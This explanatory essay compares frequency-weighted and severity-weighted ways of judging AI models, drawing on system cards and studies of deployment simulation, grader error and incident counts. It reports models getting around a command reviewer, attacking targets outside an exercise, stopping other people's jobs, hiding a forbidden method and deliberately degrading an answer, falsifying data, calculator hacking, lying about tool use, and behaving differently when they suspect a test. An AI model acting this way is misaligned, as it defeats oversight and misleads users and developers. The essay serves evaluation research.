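# Frequency-weighted and severity-weighted judgments of AI behavior

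## Two ways to add up observations of a model's behavior

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many observations of how those models behave. They test a model before release, often on tens of thousands of prompts, and sample its conversations with users afterwards. In some of these observations the model behaves badly, for example by claiming to have finished work it skipped or deleting a file that nobody asked it to touch. Someone has to combine all the observations into an overall judgment, such as that the model is fit to release or that it behaves better than the one before.

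*Frequency-weighted aggregation* means judging a model by how often it misbehaves in its actual interactions, counting each interaction equally. *Severity-weighted aggregation* means giving worse outcomes more weight and, in the extreme case, considering only the worst one. The two methods often lead to the same verdict. When they don't, more data may not help, because people who agree on every observation can still disagree about the model.

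### An invented pair of models

In a hypothetical example with simple numbers, Model A does a minor harm, such as giving a customer the wrong opening hours, in 1 of every 100 conversations. Model B does a grave harm, such as wiping the only copy of a company's records, in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. On a made-up severity scale, the minor harm counts as 1 and the grave harm as 1,000.

| | Model A | Model B |
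|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Severity of each failure | 1 | 1,000 |
| Failures in a million conversations | 10,000 | 10 |
| Expected harm per conversation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Worst outcome | 1 | 1,000 |

B is far better if we only count failures, because A fails 1,000 times as often. The two tie on *expected harm*, which is the probability of each outcome times its severity, summed over outcomes. This is 1/100 × 1 = 0.01 for A and 1/100,000 × 1,000 = 0.01 for B. Anyone who looks only at the worst outcome will prefer A, because B's worst outcome is 1,000 times as bad.

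Each of these verdicts is reasonable for somebody. A customer who plans to have one conversation and wants it to go well has good reason to care about the count. A company that runs millions of conversations and can afford to pay for any single accident will care about the total cost, which expected harm measures. For a hospital that could never recover from losing its records, no number of pleasant conversations makes up for that loss.

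A and B tie in expected harm only because the scale counts one wiped archive as equal to 1,000 wrong opening hours. If the archive counts as 5,000, B's expected harm rises to 0.05, five times A's. If it counts as 200, B's falls to 0.002, a fifth of A's. Expected harm depends on how harms are weighted against each other, and a log of conversations can't settle those weights, so it isn't a neutral midpoint between counting failures and focusing on the worst one.

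Judging a model only by its worst outcome ignores how rare that outcome is. If B's engineers cut its failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, its worst outcome would still be 1,000, so the judgment would not change. The worst outcome observed also depends on how many conversations testers read. Someone who reads 1,000 of B's conversations will almost certainly find nothing wrong. Measures from finance such as value at risk and conditional value at risk reduce this problem by summarizing a chosen share of the worst cases instead of the single worst.

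A failure rate of ten in a million can still matter, because popular chatbots handle far more than a million conversations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that the harmful outputs of seemingly safe models are in many cases rare, but still common enough to appear at the scale of a real deployment.

### Three choices behind any summary

Anyone who sums up a model's behavior has to choose which situations to sample, what to count as a failure and how much weight each failure gets. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the probability of a severe behavior only relative to a distribution of prompts, a function that scores each response for severity, and a threshold above which a response counts. The paper tests this framework on a fairly harmless kind of misbehavior,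 enormously long or repetitive answers, and reports probabilities that varied substantially between prompt distributions. It advises treating the figures as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

**Which situations.** *Deployment traffic* is the real conversations and tasks that a released model handles. A *stress test* is an evaluation that uses situations chosen because they are likely to bring out bad behavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) describes two goals of evaluation before release that are often confused. One is to find out what a model does in very rare situations, and the other is to find out how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. For the second goal, the paper uses a *misbehavior rate*, the share of interactions in which a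 defined kind of bad behavior occurs. It measures this rate on a uniform sample of real conversations, using a *grader*, a model or person that labels each output as showing the misbehavior or not.

Stress tests also produce percentages, which are easy to mistake for misbehavior rates in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the error rates from one group of its tests are "not representative of average production traffic". (A system card is a developer's report of a model's evaluations at release.) OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly.

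The rate of a behavior can change greatly with the situation, as it did when the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, in results that OpenAI reports in the same card. The institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). After the institute rewrote the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the same model did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Neither percentage measures how often Astra would do this for ordinary customers, who seldom give it such exercises.

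However, a random sample of ordinary use can miss rare failures. In 10,000 ordinary conversations, a tester would expect to see about 100 of model A's failures and would most likely see none of B's. A tester can find B's failure by looking for it, but as Eshra and colleagues point out, a search that steers toward prompts that produce failures shows where and how a model fails, not how probable the failure is.

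A model's failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can have a second model review risky commands and block them. OpenAI tested what its models do after such a block. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, tried to get around the block in 5% of runs. Nearly all of those attempts were retries of much the same command, which the rules forbade. In 0.3% of runs, Sol went further and exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup. The same transcripts therefore give a failure rate of 5% if retries count and 0.3% if only exploits do.

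The gap is wider in a simulation that OpenAI ran on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring model graded Astra's behavior on each task from 0 to 4. It put 13.62% of the tasks at level 1 or 2, which cover lesser faults such as overstating how well the work went. It put 34 tasks, or 0.063%, at level 3 or above. Level 3 is for behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra misbehaved in about one task in seven if all of these faults count, but in about one in 1,600 if only those at level 3 or above do.

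Many evaluations give every failure the same weight without discussing the choice. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring. Of these, 79% relied mainly or wholly on the share of pass/fail outcomes, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm. A pass/fail share counts failures equally, as frequency-weighted aggregation does, but over selected prompts instead of the model's real interactions. It therefore lacks the main advantage of a frequency, which is that it describes what users will encounter.

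Some researchers do grade severity. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes training models to give a safe partial answer where they would once have refused. It reports how often a model produced unsafe content and rates the harmfulness of each response on a four-level scale. The new training also made the failures milder, which a pass/fail rate could not have shown.

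Putting severity into a formula does not end the matter, because the formula needs numbers. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score an AI agent's safety as

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation),

that is, 1 minus the expected harm. They set low severity at 0.25, medium at 0.5 and high at 1. Apply those weights to the invented models, with A's harm as low and B's as high, and A loses 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 while B loses 0.00001 × 1 = 0.00001. The tie is gone, and A now looks 250 times as harmful as B. On this scale the gravest harm counts only four times as much as the mildest, so the number of failures decides nearly everything, even though the formula is severity-weighted. Rabanser and colleagues are alert to what an average can hide. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score, on the ground that an agent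 can behave well 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, and they treat it as a separate constraint.

OpenAI's simulation provides real counts for the same exercise. Astra drew roughly 7,400 flags at level 1 or 2 and 34 at level 3 or above, a ratio of about 217 to 1. If a serious flag represents more than 217 times as much harm as a lesser one, most of the expected harm in the simulation comes from those 34 tasks; if less, most comes from the everyday overclaiming. An engineer would fix different problems first in each case.

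The weights matter less for the comparison between Astra and its predecessor. Sol drew flags at level 1 or 2 on 19.46% of the same tasks and at level 3 or above on 0.135%. Astra did better in both bands, so it comes out ahead whatever a serious flag is worth relative to a lesser one. Weights decide a comparison when the orders cross, as they do for A and B. (A crossing can also hide inside a total: Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, though it drew fewer flags overall.)

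### Whether to use a model, and what it values

People usually want a summary of a model's behavior for one of two reasons. Some need to decide whether to release the model or use it for a particular job. Others want to know the model's values, meaning the aims and scruples it acquired in training, because these affect how it would act in untested situations.

The answers can differ, as in a case Anthropic described in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill in cybersecurity. Anthropic called it "the best-aligned model that we have released to date", where *aligned* means roughly that a model's aims and conduct fit what its developers intend. In the same passage, it judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It explained this by comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful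 than a novice but is hired for harder climbs and leads clients to more dangerous places. Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions at a uniquely low rate, but when it did, the consequences tended to be more dramatic than with less capable models. This is close to the invented pair, with Mythos Preview in the place of B and the earlier models nearer to A.

It also accounts for how people use and supervise the model, which the figures for A and B leave out. Anthropic's staff trusted Mythos Preview with more access and watched it less closely, so part of the risk came from the work people gave it. A release decision should account for that risk, along with the model's benefits and any safeguards. Based on the same record of behavior, Anthropic supported some uses and advised against others. It decided that the model's usefulness, above all for defending computer systems, justified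 sharing it with a limited group, but urged those users to keep it away from settings where a reckless act could do damage that is hard to reverse.

Someone judging a model's values should weigh incidents differently from someone making a decision about its use. Anthropic recorded two relevant incidents with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. In the other, the model found the exact answer to an estimation question using a method it had been told not to use. It didn't disclose this, worked the problem again, and reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. The shutdown did more damage, so it should weigh more in a decision about use. The estimation incident did hardly any damage but probably reveals more about the model's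 values, because carelessness or a misunderstanding could explain the shutdown but is unlikely to explain the concealment. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during similar cover-ups, it found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. Its monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool, so they would barely affect a frequency-weighted summary.

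A low rate of misbehavior can also be a good sign about how a model will behave in use but weak evidence about its values. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's tests, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra remarked in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Because of this and the short testing period of three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

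## Measuring how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use

A model has no ordinary use to measure before its release, so a developer who wants to estimate its misbehavior rate at that point has to get conversations from another source. Williams and colleagues use conversations with the previous model, in a method they call Deployment Simulation. They compared their forecasts with what the new models did after release, and reported both the method's failures and its successes.

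### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and throw away the reply and everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
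4. Fix a grader's instructions for each kind of misbehavior, old or new, and count the share of replies it flags. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

The new model writes only one reply, continuing a conversation between the user and its predecessor. The simulation therefore doesn't capture how the new model might have steered the user differently earlier in the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

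Because the method samples messages, a conversation with forty user messages is forty times as likely to contribute a given draw as a conversation with one. The resulting rates are per reply, or "turn". Frequency-weighted aggregation counts every interaction equally, so it requires a decision about what one interaction is. If the unit is a turn, people with long conversations affect the result more.

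The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of behavior. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concerned honesty, such as inventing the result of a web search or claiming to have finished a task. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

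The main test used GPT-5.4. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until April 21, so the team couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to them. The team ran the method on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

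### How close the forecasts came

A developer may first want to know whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, which samples real conversations at random, with Challenging Prompts, a set of real user messages chosen because they had drawn bad replies from earlier models. OpenAI already used this set for its system cards.

The two methods could be compared on nine kinds of harmful content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%), little better than chance. For help with violent crime, for example, the share of unsafe replies to the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns.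 Deployment Simulation had correctly predicted a fall. In three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed, it had found no extremist content from any of the models, so it predicted no direction.

The advantage disappears for smaller changes. In the other 14 cases, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. Over 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by ratio. The method therefore separates common misbehavior from rare misbehavior well, but the individual forecasts could still be wrong, since forecasts that were all ten times too high would correlate perfectly with the real rates. The median error is more useful here. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary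 for general readers, reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

Six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show the range. All figures are per 100,000 turns.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
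| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer to the truth in the first three rows than the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave just like GPT-5.2, but the assumption was closer in the last three. Across all 20 categories, the simulation scored better than the assumption in 11, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If neither approach had any advantage, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

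The score behind this test rates a forecast by how improbable it makes the observed counts. If the grader flags K of N replies and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. Common misbehavior dominates it. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5 and the forecast for fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5. The error on fabricated facts nevertheless costs about forty times as much, because the grader flagged fabricated facts about seventy times as often. The test is itself frequency-weighted, and a forecaster could do well on it while being badly wrong about the rare categories, some of which are the gravest.

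Adding the 20 real rates for GPT-5.4 gives a total in which fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty, false claims of completion and lies about tools make up about 72% of the flags. Extremism, self-harm and help with violent crime together make up less than 2%.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It was more accurate than the naive assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers most need to know about the large changes, so this result counts in the method's favor. But the assumption of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and a developer can't know before release which categories those will be.

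The simulation beat rate estimates derived from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues had to correct an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates, which made their own method look less impressive. Because the correction came after the results, they don't treat the finding as confirmation of their hypothesis.

### The calculator error

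Calculator hacking, the worst miss in the table, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in training in a way the developers didn't intend. Calculator hacking does little direct harm, but it misleads users about where an answer came from.

When the team later ran the automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the audit found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release. This was the only significant new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period. It was also fairly common, so this result is little evidence of how well the audit would find something rarer.

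The simulation predicted that the behavior would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4, a sixfold drop from GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, a threefold rise.

A forecast like this can fail because users change what they ask or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Since the model and conversations were the same, a gap between the simulated and real rates suggested a difference in the setting. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from that difference. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the simulated setting had matched the real product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

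They suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. The explanation is plausible for a behavior that depends on a browsing tool, though forecasts for later models are needed to show how much the fix helped.

Tools pose a harder problem for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other programs. One task can involve hundreds of these steps. A developer can't let an unreleased model repeat them on live systems, because it might do the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools. They gave it the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

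They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff and had a third model pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run. The model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra materials and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about what guessing would produce. A more capable judge might still find differences. But when GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this setting, its misbehavior rates were also close to the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the setting works.

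### Tests that models recognize

Another advantage of randomly sampling real conversations over running stress tests is that real conversations rarely look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users trying out what the model could do.

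This matters for an average because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 replies when it believes a conversation is real and in 1 of 10,000 when it suspects a test. If it recognizes every test, the measured rate will be about 1 in 10,000, however many tests the developer runs. If it suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary conversations, its rate there will be

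0.95 × 1/1,000 + 0.05 × 1/10,000 = 0.000955,

or about 1 in 1,050. The tests understate the real rate almost tenfold. Running more of them narrows the margin of error, but around the wrong number.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning (its *chain of thought*) for thoughts about how someone might be overseeing or grading it. They found such thoughts in 62% of runs in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the developers don't share) and in 76% of runs in tests for reward hacking. The figure was 0.12% in real conversations and 0.076% in simulated ones. A monitoring model also rated how much these thoughts affected the model's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings averaged 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real conversations.

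So the bias in the invented example is a realistic worry, though we can't tell its size or even its direction from these scores. OpenAI has acknowledged elsewhere that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests on current models. Deployment Simulation avoids much of the problem, provided that the model's behavior is as similar in simulated and real conversations as its suspicion of being tested is.

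### Whose conversations count

A uniform sample represents only the conversations it draws from. The ChatGPT sample left out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's own employees, the coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products. Williams and colleagues therefore say their rates best represent the traffic left after these exclusions.

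These exclusions could matter a good deal. People may choose a Temporary Chat for subjects they want to keep private, and a model working through Codex or the API can often do things that a chatbot can't. In a hypothetical case where the excluded traffic made up a third of all use and had three times the misbehavior rate of the measured traffic, the overall rate would be about 1.7 times the measured one.

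Rates also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting its models' instructions during those weeks, which may account for some of the variation. Still, a single misbehavior rate for a model doesn't show this variation, and a small difference between two models may reflect the weeks sampled more than the models. The team now thinks that sampling only the most recent conversations would have improved its forecasts.

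Outside researchers face a more basic obstacle, since companies rarely share users' conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their conversations. The team had newer models regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more.

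That is a respectable result for conversations two or three years old. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehavior tied to agents and tools as for the other kinds. WildChat contains little that resembles work with agents and tools. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one or two messages, and 3% of the conversations contained only a greeting.

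Public data allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. They compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages artificial conversations to bring out high-stakes misbehavior such as deception or resisting oversight. Eleven models were on both lists, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of those models in the same order.

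Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the two methods agree, and say they don't know which is right. A model's everyday conduct may help predict how it behaves when the stakes are high. Or common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, may also drive the Petri scores, so that both methods mostly measure ordinary quality. If the second explanation is right, an average over stress tests may be a poor measure of severe behavior, because minor failures can dominate the average even when the scenarios are dangerous.

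### When the grader is wrong

All these rates are based on what a grader flagged, and graders make mistakes. When misbehavior is rare, most of the flags can be false alarms even if the grader is very accurate.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 turns, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 1 of every 10,000 turns without misbehavior. In a million turns, there are 10 real cases and about 100 false alarms. About 10 of every 11 flags are therefore false, and the measured rate is about 11 per 100,000, compared with a true rate of 1 per 100,000.

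More generally,

measured rate = s × p + f × (1 − p),

where p is the true rate, s is the share of real cases the grader catches, and f is the share of innocent turns it wrongly flags. When p is much smaller than f, the measured rate mostly reflects the grader. If the developer in the example cut the true rate in half, the measured rate would fall only from 11 to 10.5, and the improvement would be almost invisible. The same grader would do little harm to an estimate for fabricated facts, which OpenAI found in about 322 of 100,000 turns. Ten false alarms per 100,000 would barely change that figure.

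For OpenAI's rarest categories, the example is too pessimistic. In GPT-5.2's real conversations, the grader flagged extremism in only 0.8 of every 100,000 turns. Its false-alarm rate there can't have been higher than that, since the total includes any false alarms. But some or all of those flags could still be wrong. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for its system cards, but their paper gives no false-alarm rates.

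Checking forecasts after release doesn't solve this problem, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the later measurement. A grader that regularly mistakes dark fiction for extremism can make that mistake in both, so the two numbers may agree closely and both be wrong. The correlation of 0.91 shows that the simulation predicts what the graders will flag. Someone has to read the replies to find out how well those flags match real misbehavior.

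A grader's score on a validation set can also mislead if misbehavior is more common there than in real use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, tested AI judges that look for problems by noticing when users become frustrated or upset. Her test set deliberately contained more bad behavior than ordinary traffic does, which is sensible for comparing judges because a natural sample would contain too few bad cases to learn from. But if half the turns in a set were bad, about 99.99% of the flags from the grader in the example would be correct, compared with about 9% in ordinary traffic.

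False alarms are easy to correct. In the example, a person could read all 110 flagged turns in a day or so and throw out the false ones. Missed cases are much harder to find because they are among the million or so turns that nobody flagged.

Some of OpenAI's graders also depend on the model's written reasoning. For instance, they count a fabricated fact only when the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. A later model that left such indications out of its reasoning would seem to improve even if it misled users just as often. Outside researchers usually can't see this reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader in the WildChat test, the average error for these kinds of misbehavior rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

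### The limits of a million conversations

A random sample can miss rare behaviors even if the graders are perfect. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The team's conclusion that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new kind of misalignment also covers only behaviors more common than about 1 in 35,000 turns, assuming the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in the sample of 700,000.

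Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss it, since the chance of catching even one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. Estimating the probability of such a failure calls for methods that oversample dangerous situations and then correct for the oversampling.

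## How a small failure rate becomes many incidents

To turn a misbehavior rate into a number of incidents, we need to know how many interactions it applies to. If each of n interactions fails with probability p, independently of the others, then

expected incidents = n × p

chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The second formula is 1 minus the chance that nothing goes wrong. One interaction goes well with probability 1 − p, and all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. Every other outcome includes at least one incident.

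For a failure that occurs once in a million interactions, the formulas give:

| Interactions | Expected incidents | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

If an AI system fails on average once in a million interactions, a batch of a million has a 37% chance of containing no incidents, because other batches contain two or three. In a billion interactions, the number of incidents will usually be within about 60 of 1,000.

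Only the second formula requires failures to be independent. The expected number of failures is n × p even when they share a cause and occur in clusters, though the actual number can then be far from n × p.

The range of volumes in the table is realistic. An evaluation may cover thousands of examples, while a released model may process billions of queries a day, as Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out.

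### A rate per what?

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could refer to replies, conversations, users or tasks. In an invented example, a model fails in 1 of every 100,000 replies. A conversation has 10 replies, and a regular user gets 4 replies a day. The model also works as an agent on tasks of 300 steps, and each step carries the same risk as a reply. The chance of at least one failure in a task is

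1 − (1 − 0.00001)^300 = 0.002996,

or about 1 in 330. The same formula gives the other rows.

| Unit | Replies or steps | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Conversation | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Agent task | 300 | 1 in 330 |
| One user's year | 1,460 | 1 in 69 |

All four rows describe the same model. A company could advertise the first row and a critic could quote the last, and both would be telling the truth. Someone who gives the agent 1,000 tasks a year should expect about three failures.

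The volume has to be in the same unit as the failure rate, and companies don't always publish it that way. In 2026 OpenAI said that its API was processing more than 15 billion tokens (pieces of words) per minute, or about 22 trillion a day. That is 22 billion requests a day if a typical request uses 1,000 tokens, but 2.2 billion if it uses 10,000. The same failure rate per request would give ten times as many incidents under the first assumption as under the second.

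OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, as the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The available message counts are older, from mid-2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives about 2.5 billion messages a day, and the Greek news site Reporter.gr, in *OpenAI*, cites a company figure of more than 3 billion. If the average user still sends as many messages as in mid-2025, 1.2 billion users send between 4.3 and 5.1 billion a day. The true figure may be higher, since OpenAI found in 2026 that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

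Williams and colleagues measured calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns. If ChatGPT received 5 billion messages a day and replied once to each, that rate would produce about 1.8 million incidents a day, nearly all of them trivial.

### Risky situations and bad replies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. It gives each estimate as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages. The last column below applies the user shares to 1.2 billion people, assuming those shares haven't changed since.

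| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, at 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. In the second row, the share of messages covers a wider category than the share of users because it also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI warns that all the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

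Journalists soon converted the percentages into absolute numbers. The Decoder, an AI news site, calculated that 560,000 of the 800 million weekly users at the time might show signs of psychosis each week and 1.2 million might show suicidal tendencies. The German site heise online, in *ChatGPT*, reported the 0.15% as a share of weekly conversations and multiplied it by the number of users to get 1.2 million conversations. That figure is correct for people, but the number of conversations may be different because one person can have many in a week.

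The psychosis figures also provide a check on the conversion formula. In mid-2025, the average weekly user sent about 30 messages a week. If each message had an independent 0.01% chance of showing signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.3% of users would send at least one such message in a week. OpenAI's estimate is 0.07%, so the formula overstates the number of people by a factor of about four. This is probably because a person in crisis sends several such messages and some people write far more than others.

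None of these figures counts failures by the model. A suicidal person who writes to ChatGPT and gets a good answer is not an incident. To count incidents, we need

incidents = messages × share that are risky × share of risky messages answered badly.

Of the assumed 5 billion messages a day, 0.05%, or 2.5 million, contain possible signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A model that answers 1% of these badly gives 25,000 bad replies a day, and one that answers 0.1% badly gives 2,500.

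OpenAI's announcement doesn't give that last share for ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that updates cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but doesn't give the starting rate. It also reports that the new model behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations on the subject. Those conversations were a stress test, so it would be a mistake to use the remaining 9% in the formula, which would give 225,000 bad replies a day. Even a perfect sample would leave some doubt, because the clinicians who judged replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

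*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, comes closer to measuring Claude's own conduct. The study used a model to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", on a scale from none to severe. A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that go against their values.

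The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, found in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Examples included Claude confirming a user's belief in a government plot. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the rate was 1 in 2,100 for potential distortion of value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for potential distortion of actions. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

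That last figure, like OpenAI's, measures how often risky situations arise, not how badly Claude responds to them. The reality distortion figure counts risky situations that also got a bad response, so it can be used directly as p in n × p. Sharma and colleagues multiply both rates by an assumed 100 million chatbot conversations a day and get about 76,000 conversations with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. They call the 100 million conservative because ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so their estimate applies Claude's rates to a chatbot of roughly ChatGPT's size rather than to Claude's own traffic.

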